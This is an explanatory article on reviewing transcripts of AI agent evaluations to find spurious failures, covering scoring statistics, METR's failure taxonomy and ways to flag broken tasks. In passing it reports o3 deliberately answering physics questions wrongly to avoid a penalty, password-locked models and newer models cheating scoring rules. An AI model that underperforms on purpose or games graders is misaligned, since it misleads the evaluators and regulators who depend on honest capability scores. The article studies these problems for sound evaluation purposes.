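# Transcript review in AI capability evaluations: how spurious failures are found and fixed

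## How an agent evaluation produces a score, and where a false failure can enter

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Many of these tests now involve agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work on a task over many steps. The evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks and reports how many it solved. Companies and governments rely on these scores when they choose between models or judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

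Some recorded failures are not evidence of the model's ability. For example, a tool may have been broken, the instructions may have left out something the agent needed, or the grading program may have rejected a correct answer. Transcript review means reading the record of each attempt, called a transcript, log, trace or trajectory, to find such failures.

### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in computer security, the task is to break into a vulnerable system and find a short string of hidden text, called the flag. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They ran each of the 40 capture-the-flag exercises in the Cybench benchmark ten times, for a total of 400 runs, using *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source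 framework for running evaluations.

The harness is the infrastructure that starts tasks, enforces limits, records what happens and calls the grader. It first loads the task by reading the instructions and expected answer from a dataset, then starts a sandbox, where the agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. For Cybench, the sandbox was a Kali Linux container with a command shell and a Python interpreter.

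Next the scaffold prompts the model. The scaffold is the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory handling. Dubois and colleagues told their agents that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but did not explicitly tell them that they were being evaluated.

The model and the scaffold then work in a loop. The model writes some text, often including reasoning, and makes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces its next step. The loop can run for a handful of steps or for thousands.

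A run ends when the agent submits an answer or hits a limit. In Inspect, the limit can be on messages, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time or cost. How long an agent can keep working varies widely, even on similar puzzles. The Cybench runs allowed 2.5 million tokens each, with no cap on actions or clock time, while a capture-the-flag example in the Inspect tutorial stops after 30 messages by default.

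Finally, the grader decides whether the run passed. For a capture-the-flag task, it only has to look for the right string. Other tasks need unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a second language model acting as judge, or an inspection of what the agent left behind. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses the last approach to grade agents on customer-service requests from a simulated customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and will settle for whichever option saves more money. The agent never sees the answer key. It passes if the shop's database ends up in exactly the expected state and the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the two options.

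### What the transcript contains

A good transcript preserves all of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into inputs, execution and outputs, and they also track which component produces each piece. Roughly, the pieces line up like this:

| Part of the transcript | Contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions and constraints | Benchmark |
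| Inputs | Tool definitions, scaffold prompts, stop conditions | Scaffold |
| Inputs | Any model-level system prompt | Model provider |
| Execution | Reasoning, messages, requests for tools | Model |
| Execution | Tool results, error messages, changes to files or databases | Sandbox, by way of the scaffold's tools |
| Outputs | Final submission | Model |
| Outputs | Grader's input, rule or rubric, and verdict | Benchmark |

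The boundaries are less clear in practice. Benchmarks often include their own scaffold, and model providers build some of the tool handling into their interfaces, so it can take work to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Terminology also varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the infrastructure an "evaluation harness".

It helps to distinguish what an agent says it did from what it actually did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A reviewer who has the messages but lacks the final state of the environment or the grader's verdict is missing evidence needed to tell whether the score is correct.

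### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

Models sample their output with some randomness, so the same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. Suppose there are $T$ tasks with $n$ runs each, and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of the runs on task $i$. The pass rate is the average share of successes:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

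Two other measures ask what happens over $k$ attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k (read "pass hat k"). The usual estimates are:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The term $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways of picking $k$ runs out of the $n$ recorded. Pass^k is the share of those picks that contain only successes, and pass@k is one minus the share that contain only failures. With 6 successes in 10 runs and $k=3$, there are 120 possible picks. Of these, 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 17%, and 4 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 97%.

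Plugging the observed rate of 60% into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead of counting gives a biased estimate, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows. The estimate is too low on average because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, so an observed rate that is too low reduces the result more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

The same model can score very differently depending on the measure. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples to get one right. Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the rate of passing a task on all eight tries, was only about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been around 2%,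 so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. The average success rate doesn't show this variation. A broken task is an extreme case, because its success rate is zero for every agent.

### Four ways in for a false failure

Four things other than the model can make a run go wrong: the infrastructure, the scaffold, the task and the grader.

Infrastructure means the systems that run the agent, including the harness, the sandbox and the service that hosts the model. The container might run out of memory while the agent is cracking a password, or the server it was told to attack might never have started. Faults like these tend to leave error messages in the tool results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government evaluators, warns that a model may also run in a degraded state, for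 instance because the host has stored its weights at lower precision or misconfigured the template that formats the conversation. A degraded model gives worse answers without producing an error message.

A scaffold can make a model fail a task it is able to do. For example, the scaffold might shorten long tool results to save space and cut the line containing the flag. Or the benchmark's instructions might contradict the scaffold's own prompt, and the agent might follow the wrong one. Step and token limits can also cause failures, although the harness usually enforces them. Whether these failures are false depends on what the evaluation claims to measure. If it claims to measure a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a token budget that stops the agent early makes the score wrong, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. If it claims only to measure this model with this scaffold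 and budget, the limit is part of what is being tested and the failure is valid.

A false failure can also come from the task itself, through its instructions, starting files or answer key. Yao and colleagues wanted every τ-bench task to have exactly one correct final database state. If the instructions for the simulated customer don't specify a payment method, the customer may name different cards in different runs. At most one of those cards will match the answer key, even if the agent acts correctly every time. Yao and colleagues had to read trial runs and rewrite the instructions until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained.

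Grading is the last stage at which good work can be turned into a failure. In an algebra example from the Inspect documentation, "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer, but a grader that compares strings fails one of them. The flag-finding examples avoid a similar problem by passing any submission that contains the flag, even if the agent writes a full sentence around it. Sometimes reasonable people could disagree about whether a grader is too strict. For example, an agent that tells the τ-bench customer she will save "about 54 dollars" fails because it leaves out the four cents.

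Evaluators call a failure spurious when it does not reflect the model's ability and a generally applicable fix would remove it. They call a failure real when it points to a limit of the model, and a tradeoff failure when the fix might do harm on other tasks.

### What twenty broken tasks do to a score

Take an evaluation of 100 tasks, of which 20 are broken in such a way that nobody can pass them. The agent solves 60% of the sound ones. That gives 48 passes from 80 sound tasks and none from the other 20, and the evaluator reports 48%. In general, if a share $b$ of the tasks is broken and the agent solves a share $p$ of the rest, then

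$$\text{reported score} = (1-b)\times p = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

Of the 52 recorded failures, 32 are on sound tasks and are the agent's own. The other 20 are on broken tasks. If the broken tasks are about as hard as the others, the agent would have solved 12 of them once repaired and failed 8 anyway, so the faults lower its score by 12 points rather than 20. But long and complicated tasks have more parts that can break, so the broken tasks may be harder than average. In that case, the true figure for all 100 tasks is somewhat below 60%.

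A reader who sees only the 48% score can't tell whether the failures came from the agent or from broken tasks. An agent that solves 48% of tasks would get this score on a flawless benchmark, and so would an agent that solves 80% of the working tasks when 40% of all tasks are broken. The score can't distinguish these cases because each run is recorded only as a pass or a fail, and a crashed container produces the same "fail" as a model that didn't know what to do.

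NAAIMES rightly recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals, but these account for sampling error, not for errors caused by broken tasks. A standard 95% interval for 48 passes in 100 tasks runs from about 38% to 58%, which excludes the 60%. Adding more tasks of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong score.

Extra runs per task do not help much either. However many attempts the agent gets, pass@k can never rise above 80% when 20 of 100 tasks are impossible. Intermittent faults behave differently. Imagine an agent that would solve a certain task every time, on a harness that crashes in one run out of ten. Its pass rate on the task is 90% and its pass@5 is practically 100%, but its pass^5 is 59%. A reader would take this for an unreliable agent, when the unreliable part is the harness. (Even these figures assume that the crashes strike independently. Anthropic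 notes that runs which fail because of a shared limit, such as too little memory, are not independent.)

Results for individual tasks can hint at false failures. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 tries, the task is most often broken. But some tasks are just too hard, and they produce the same scores. Evaluators have to examine the runs to tell the two apart, which is why NAAIMES tells them to keep full logs, not just summary statistics. Its guide mainly covers tests simpler than agent evaluations, but the advice matters even more for agents because their runs are much more complex.

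### Why it matters that the score is too low

Whether a score that is too low is a safe mistake depends on the decision based on it. It is a safe mistake for a shop deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds, because the shop loses only a little money by keeping its human staff longer than necessary.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a low score is the reassuring result. Suppose a developer has promised to add strong safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. If twenty broken tasks lower the score from 60% to 48%, the developer can release the model without those safeguards, even if everyone has acted in good faith. Regulators have noticed this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art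 elicitation that minimises under-elicitation. Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools, scaffold or training that brings out what a model can do, and under-elicitation is doing too little of it. The code also requires the methods to match what potential misusers could manage, which makes sense because a criminal who finds that a software package is missing will install it and continue.

False passes also occur, for example when an agent finds the answer online instead of working it out. These raise the score, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out the false failures.

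Some faults don't change how models rank. If the same 20 tasks out of 100 are impossible for every model, a model that solves 60% of sound tasks will score 48%, and one that solves 50% will score 40%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the order stays the same. A fault that affects one model more than another can reverse the order. Suppose a scaffold misreads the format of the stronger model's tool requests, and this makes the model fail a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise solve. Its score drops from 60% to 48%, below the other model's 50%.

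Giving both models the same conditions does not prevent this, because both models in that example used the same scaffold. NAAIMES recommends always grading every model the same way, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation, since a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

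## Telling real failures from spurious ones

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, introduced the division into real, spurious and tradeoff failures in guidelines it wrote in March 2024. METR wanted to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work on it, because someone who stole the model or users who tried many prompts would do some of that work. Evaluators can't do all of it in advance, so METR's shortcut was to do some basic elicitation, examine the remaining failures, and estimate which of them more work would easily remove.

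An evaluator who calls a failure spurious is therefore predicting that a little training data, a small change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and that the same fix would work on almost any other task. A failure is real if nobody can see an obvious fix. The labels affect the score because METR has evaluators correct spurious failures, but not real ones, even in the final test.

### What goes in each category

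METR splits spurious failures into bugs and agent underperformance. A bug can be in the agent's code (the scaffold cuts off part of the task description), in the task (the grader marks correct work as wrong) or in the infrastructure (the run crashes or has the wrong token limit). METR counts all bugs as spurious and defines bugs broadly. If the instructions are ambiguous and the agent scores badly because it chose a reasonable interpretation, METR calls that a task bug. Task bugs also include difficulties that the human testers never met, such as a web service that blocks visitors who behave like bots.

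An agent underperforms when it does worse than the model could, even though nothing has broken. METR traces underperformance to the model's disposition, its tools or its knowledge. Disposition covers habits like refusing, doing half the task and suggesting that someone else finish it, waiting for an approval that will never come, or deciding that a hard task must contain a mistake. METR counts a failure from missing knowledge as spurious only if adding the same text to every task's prompt would supply that knowledge. The text could give today's date or explain how the tools work. If the agent fails because it lacked a hint for a single puzzle, METR calls the failure real.

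Other real failures include reasoning badly about probabilities, losing track of the goal and not understanding a technical subject. METR also counts a failure as real if the ideal tool would take a lot of labour to find or build, though such failures have as much to do with the scaffold as with the model. A real failure is therefore one with no easy workaround, even if the model isn't entirely at fault.

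Tradeoffs are mostly matters of judgement. Some agents drop an approach at the first error and others stick with a hopeless one for too long, so telling agents to be more persistent would help the first kind of run and hurt the second. Agents also summarize their earlier work to save space. A summary that is too short leaves out something important, while one that is too long fills up the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

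### Recognising a bad habit

Disposition failures are the hardest to identify, because an agent that didn't bother and an agent that didn't know how can hand in the same wrong answer. METR gives three tests for a spurious one:

- A person who is attentive and can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the subject and no special knowledge of the task, could notice the mistake and correct it.
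- Developers could train GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, to identify examples with high accuracy.
- The mistake appears several times, and mostly in the same direction.

Using a non-expert is meant to rule out missing expertise as the cause of a failure. A non-expert can see that an agent has stopped to wait for a human who isn't there, but it takes a cryptographer to see that its attack on a cipher could not have worked. The GPT-4 test is presumably included because developers can train against a mistake that a model can recognise, or catch it with an automatic check.

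A constant bias in an agent's estimates is easier to correct than poor judgement. If the agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a line in the prompt might be enough, but no single instruction will help if it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others. METR therefore lists misjudging how many tokens different approaches will need as a real failure when the errors go in both directions.

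A reviewer needs more than one transcript to check whether a failure recurs. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a more systematic way to check. The system groups an agent's failures by cause and generates a description for each group that must fit the failures inside it and exclude similar ones outside. In one example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report. The description "stops after computing without delivering the required file" also covers the same lapse in database and spreadsheet tasks, but not a run in which the agent tried to write the file and the write failed. This distinction is also useful for METR's purposes, because the failed write might be a fault in the sandbox.

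METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and no experiment had confirmed that the categories are natural clusters or behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Borderline cases

If an agent refuses on ethical grounds to attack a server, METR calls the failure spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) would probably remove the refusal. That label is right if the evaluation is meant to show what a criminal could do with a stolen copy of the model. But a company that wants the model for its own security team would be buying one that refuses, so it would be odd to count the refusal as a pass.

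Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where the model declines outright, from soft ones, where it stops engaging without an explanation. Soft refusals are hard to spot because they look much like giving up. Deliberate failure is even harder to detect. They cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well. A reviewer without access to that reasoning would count the wrong answers as real failures. METR's guidelines suggest testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has learned to act less capable unless it sees a password, to find out whether the score still reflects the model's full ability.

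Giving up early counts as a spurious failure if the agent abandons the task with plenty of budget left, but as a tradeoff if it is too quick to abandon one particular approach. In a clear example of a spurious failure from METR's 2024 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent had to find the word behind a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a text. It wrote a script to try combinations of letters, ran it once and submitted the word "fence", apparently at random. A reviewer needs no expertise to see what went wrong there, but if the agent had tried eight methods before stopping, the reviewer would have to know whether a ninth was worth trying.

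Running out of tokens can get any of the three labels:

| Why the agent ran out | METR's label |
|---|---|
| The evaluators set the wrong limit | Spurious (infrastructure bug) |
| It chose a strategy that it could have known was unlikely to fit the budget | Spurious (disposition) |
| It checked each step very carefully for mistakes | Tradeoff |
| It misjudged what its approaches would cost, sometimes too high and sometimes too low | Real |

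All four transcripts end the same way, so the reviewer has to read back to the point where the agent chose its approach. Even then, the second row is hard to distinguish from the third, because an agent that checks everything could often have known that it would run out. Checking everything is still a tradeoff, because telling the agent to check less would hurt its performance on tasks where checking helps.

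METR counts tools that don't work properly as bugs, and bugs are spurious failures. But if a browsing tool misreads one website and the fix is extra code for that site, METR says to treat the failure as underperformance, because an evaluator who writes special code for every site in the test is fitting the agent to the test. A browser that garbled every page would be a bug. The rule that bugs are always spurious is therefore partly true by definition, since a fault with no general fix isn't called a bug.

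### The GPT-4o study

METR applied the scheme in its evaluation of GPT-4o. The agent had a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a way to submit answers, and it attempted 77 tasks ten times each. The tasks ranged from checking credit card numbers to breaking a cipher. Trained annotators reviewed 152 failed runs and identified the most important mistake in each. METR judged 78 of these mistakes spurious (51%), 68 real (45%) and 6 tradeoffs (4%).

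METR also sorted the mistakes by type. The most common was bad reasoning (43 cases), followed by flawed plans (25), answers submitted too early (18), bad code (15) and misread tool results (12). The agent made all of these mistakes itself. Fewer than 3% of METR's runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, and METR left those out of its scores. So the 51% is closer to an estimate of how often the model failed because of habits that training could remove than to the share of failures caused by broken tasks.

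If the 152 runs were a random sample, that 51% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, giving a range of 43% to 59%. A bigger worry is whether the labels were right. METR made a small attempt to check this by removing one kind of mistake and observing the result.

Evaluators chose ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. They rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several alternatives for its next action, and used the first one without the mistake. They then let the run continue, stepping in again whenever the agent made another such jump. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three failed because the agent got stuck repeating the same action until it ran out of tokens.

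With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval around four out of ten is about 12% to 74%, and it should be wider if runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. METR also picked the runs from tasks where it expected many spurious failures, and it picked a type of mistake that seemed easy to patch. If the result applied to all 78 spurious failures, patching could rescue between about 9 and about 58 of them, before allowing for this selection.

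The design has no control group either. Some of the ten runs might have succeeded if METR had rewound them and let the model try again. To measure what the patching added, METR would have needed a second set of reruns without the filter.

Still, the experiment can show whether the agent would have failed without the mistake, which labelling can't. In six of the ten runs, a reviewer had called a jump to a conclusion the "most important mistake", but the agent would have failed anyway. METR also gave 20 examples of the mistake to GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, which recognised all 20. This suggests that a model could catch these jumps automatically, but because the check included only bad actions, it can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems, describes DoVer, a later method that extends the rewinding idea by intervening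 in a run and executing it again to test explanations of its failure.

### Why fixable failures leave the ceiling open

The same year, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. They did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had raised the models' performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. METR had the same difficulty with an early checkpoint of the full o1 model.

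A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because it might succeed on another attempt or with a different set-up. For example, an agent might pass 40 tasks out of 100, and a reviewer might think that 40 of the 60 failures are fixable. The score would be 80% if every fix led to a success, or 56% if only four in ten did, as in METR's patching experiment. Either score would pass a 50% threshold for extra safeguards, but the recorded 40% would not.

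Taking the 80% as the ceiling doesn't help much, because it assumes that all 20 real failures are correctly labelled and would still be failures after another month of work. No number of failed attempts can rule out a better prompt. Evaluators can get closer to a ceiling if they can do more with the model than ordinary users can, and partly for this reason METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning in its guidelines. Evaluators can also ask the developer. For its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained a statement that OpenAI had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR had no independent way to check this.

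### Does the label depend on how hard the evaluator tries?

A problem with this scheme is that whether a failure counts as spurious seems to depend partly on the evaluator. If a failure is spurious whenever better elicitation would remove it, a hard-working evaluator will find more spurious failures than a lazy one, even in the same transcripts.

The effort evaluators put into each model varies. METR spent about one workday on each of a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it said was less than it had spent on some earlier models. Effort on the scaffold can make a big difference to the results. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which they succeed half the time. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough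 because the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

Later work on scaffolds extends the objection. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the program around the model (their "harness", roughly the scaffold here) often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) matches failures in planning, tool use and handling long contexts with changes to the agent's context, tools or loop that can make up for them. METR lists trouble using information from earlier in the context as a real failure, but if a change to the scaffold can make up for it, it starts to look spurious.

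Under METR's definition, a failure is spurious only if the fix takes little work and is general. Someone who spends a month building a special tool for one benchmark has not shown that the original failures were spurious, because the tool took too much work and may be useless elsewhere.

I think the generality requirement is the stronger half of this reply. A task-specific hint stays task-specific however quickly someone thinks of it, and generality can be tested, at least in principle, by applying the fix to other tasks. The requirement that a fix take little effort is much vaguer. In its GPT-4o report, METR described a "simple" intervention as one that takes a few hours to implement. Under its guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but they don't have to rule out that another team could spend a week trying a hundred strategies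 and find one that works.

METR's "spurious" labels don't always meet its own standard. One staff member wrote that the criteria were rather broad and guessed, from experience with earlier models, that about half of the failures labeled spurious could be fixed with a small amount of effort. This informal estimate suggests that "potentially fixable" describes the label better than "easily fixed".

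The objection is right that the category depends on effort, but the category is still usable. Scores also depend on token budgets, and evaluators deal with this by stating the budget. They could likewise state the effort, and call a failure spurious if they expect a day's work, or a week's, to fix it. To check such claims afterwards, the guidelines suggest having another team try to improve the model's performance significantly. If that team succeeds within the stated effort, the first team labelled too many failures as real.

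### Asking what is at fault instead

Another approach is to classify failures by which part of the system went wrong, without considering fixes. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sorts failures into nine categories, including the agent, its authority to act, the environment, the evaluator and the stand-in for the human user. A travel agent that tries to spend more than its client has authorised is at fault if it had the correct limit. If the experiment's designers left out a valid rule on accessibility, the fault is in the model of the world they gave the agent. If two company databases have conflicting records of whether a parcel was shipped, the reviewer can leave the case contested instead of classing it as a success or failure.

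These categories can overlap, so a reviewer often needs to name one primary cause and several contributing ones. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of a tool call, which can fail because the agent passed a wrong argument, because the outside service was down, or because the service returned a garbled response that the agent had no code to check for. The paper's taxonomy therefore records who or what was responsible separately from what happened.

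Some checklists rely mainly on what a reader can see in the transcript. *AgentRx* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent relied on an invented claim to choose an action, or whether it had any tool that could do what the user wanted. Most reviewers would find these easier to answer than METR's question about what a hypothetical fix would do.

But knowing which component failed isn't enough to decide whether to correct the score. If the evaluator or the environment was at fault, METR would usually call it a bug, and the failure is spurious. If the agent was at fault, the failure could still be real, spurious or a tradeoff, and most of the disagreement is about these cases. All 152 mistakes in the GPT-4o study were the agent's, and METR considered half of them spurious.

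It can also be hard to say whether the model or the scaffold is at fault. GPT-4o sometimes filled a tool call with so many blank characters that the agent broke down, though a sturdier scaffold would have coped with them. METR called this failure spurious because adding error handling would be straightforward. Software developers have the same argument about commercial products. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bug reports about agents and finds that users often ask for safeguards in the program around the model, while developers may attribute the problem to the model. Both sides can be right about the cause, but it is more useful for an evaluator to ask, as METR did, whether the problem would be easy to fix.

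### What has changed with newer models

The GPT-4o study describes agents from 2024. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it again found both real and spurious failures, but it attributed the spurious ones to broken tasks. Some tasks assumed abilities or access that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. This doesn't prove that agents have lost their bad habits, but it gives reviewers a reason to look more at the test and less at the model.

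Arithmetic alone would produce some of that shift. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 45 of them, so broken tasks make up 10 of its 55 failures, or 18%. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only 4 or 5 of them, so broken tasks make up about 70% of its failures. A failed run from the stronger model is therefore much more likely to reveal a fault in the benchmark.

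When METR left out seven tasks it had identified as problematic, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The new estimate is 28% higher but still well within the original margin of error, which ran from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. GPT-5, the comparison model, gained just as much. METR also warned that this was "a highly biased procedure", since it had looked only at failed runs, where it could only find reasons to raise the score.

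Passing runs now need the same scrutiny. Newer models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR marks a run as a failure if the cheating is clear. It did this for 14 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs, which lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, a bigger change than dropping the seven tasks made. The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, which is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

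Broken tasks also matter more when the evaluator wants to know whether a model is dependable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, partly because that figure would be much more sensitive to tasks that may be broken.

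## Choosing and reading transcripts

Even a modest evaluation produces more text than its reviewers can read. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. If the average were 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about two working years to read them all.

Reviewers read a small share of the transcripts, and how they choose them limits what they can conclude. A random sample can show how common spurious failures are. Selecting runs that look odd finds faults faster but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

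Reviewers also have to decide which runs to keep. Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs from their database before they started reading. This makes the remaining transcripts easier to compare, but it can also remove evidence of infrastructure faults, because a broken sandbox often stops a run partway through. Reviewers looking for these faults should count the empty and incomplete runs before discarding them.

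### How much a random sample shows

Suppose an agent failed 400 runs. A reviewer reads a random 50 of them and judges 10 to be spurious. The best guess is that 20% of all the failures are spurious, or 80 runs. Another draw of 50 might have contained 6 or 15, though, so the reviewer needs a range. For a share $\hat p$ found in $n$ transcripts, a standard 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

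With $\hat p = 0.2$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from 11% to 33%, or 45 to 132 of the 400 failures. Adjusting for the sample being an eighth of all the failures narrows the range slightly, to about 47 to 128. If the 400 failures came from 1,000 runs, removing every fault would add at most 4.5 to 13 percentage points to the score. The reviewer would have to read about four times as many transcripts to halve the width of the range.

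A sample with no spurious failures still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If 10% of the failures were spurious, the chance of drawing 30 transcripts without a single one would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. A reviewer who finds none in 30 can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. In a set of 400 failures, that could still be almost 40 spurious ones. The usual shortcut for the upper limit is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of transcripts reviewed, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 transcripts.

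The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer draws individual runs at random. If the reviewer instead draws five tasks and reads ten failures from each, there are fewer tasks to understand, but the 50 transcripts may contain little more information than five, because a broken task can spoil all ten of its runs. If one of the five tasks is broken, the 95% interval for the share of broken tasks is about 4% to 62%.

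None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the labels, such as taking a broken tool for a clumsy agent.

### Warning signs

Reviewers can look where faults are likely instead of reading transcripts at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest most of the signs below, all of which can also appear when there is no fault.

| Warning sign | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No agent ever solves the task | Broken task or grader | The task is very hard |
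| Stronger agents fail it more often than weaker ones | Wrong answer key, or a grader that rejects careful work | It needs a skill that the other tasks don't |
| The same agent passes on some tries and fails on others | Intermittent crashes, ambiguous instructions | The task is at the edge of the agent's ability |
| The run ends at a limit, or close to one | Limit set too low, tools that waste steps | The agent got lost |
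| An agent solves hard tasks and fails easy ones | Fault in the easy tasks | What is easy for people isn't always easy for agents |
| The agent passes in suspiciously few steps | Unintended shortcut | The agent knew what to do |

Kirgis and colleagues used two of these signs on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used their findings to write a rubric for labelling transcripts, applied it to the whole benchmark, and checked the results by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in half of the 50 tasks.

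The sign about stronger agents has a basis in the theory of exam design. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summing up a model in one average score. That practice makes sense if a single underlying ability drives all the results. In that case, a more able model is more likely to get any given question right, and the result on question $j$ (call it $X_j$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong) should correlate positively with the total score $S$:

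$$r_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}>0$$

Suppose five agents solve 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tasks in total, and only the two weakest solve a particular task. The correlation between solving that task and the total number of tasks solved is −0.87, so someone should look at the task.

Truong and colleagues tried this on nine question-answering and safety benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by a related measure, the average correlation of each question with all the others, and had reviewers, many of them subject experts, check the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. They also compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Correlations found the invalid questions faster than a simpler check based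 on how much the models' results varied. Different measures caught different questions, and no single measure found all of them.

Agent evaluations rarely have enough data to use this method with confidence. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, while UK AISI's exercise had nine models from two developers. If two of five agents solve a task by luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two weakest. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) adds that the assumptions behind such statistics are often strained in AI benchmarks, which mix types of score and may have patchy data. The method also can't flag tasks that no agent solves, because their results don't vary and the correlation is undefined. Reviewers have to look for those tasks separately.

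Variation between repeats is a weaker clue. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so every task of middling difficulty varies a lot, whether or not its failures are spurious. Variation still helps reviewers find a pass and a fail by the same agent on the same task, which they can read side by side.

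### Why flagged runs give the wrong rate

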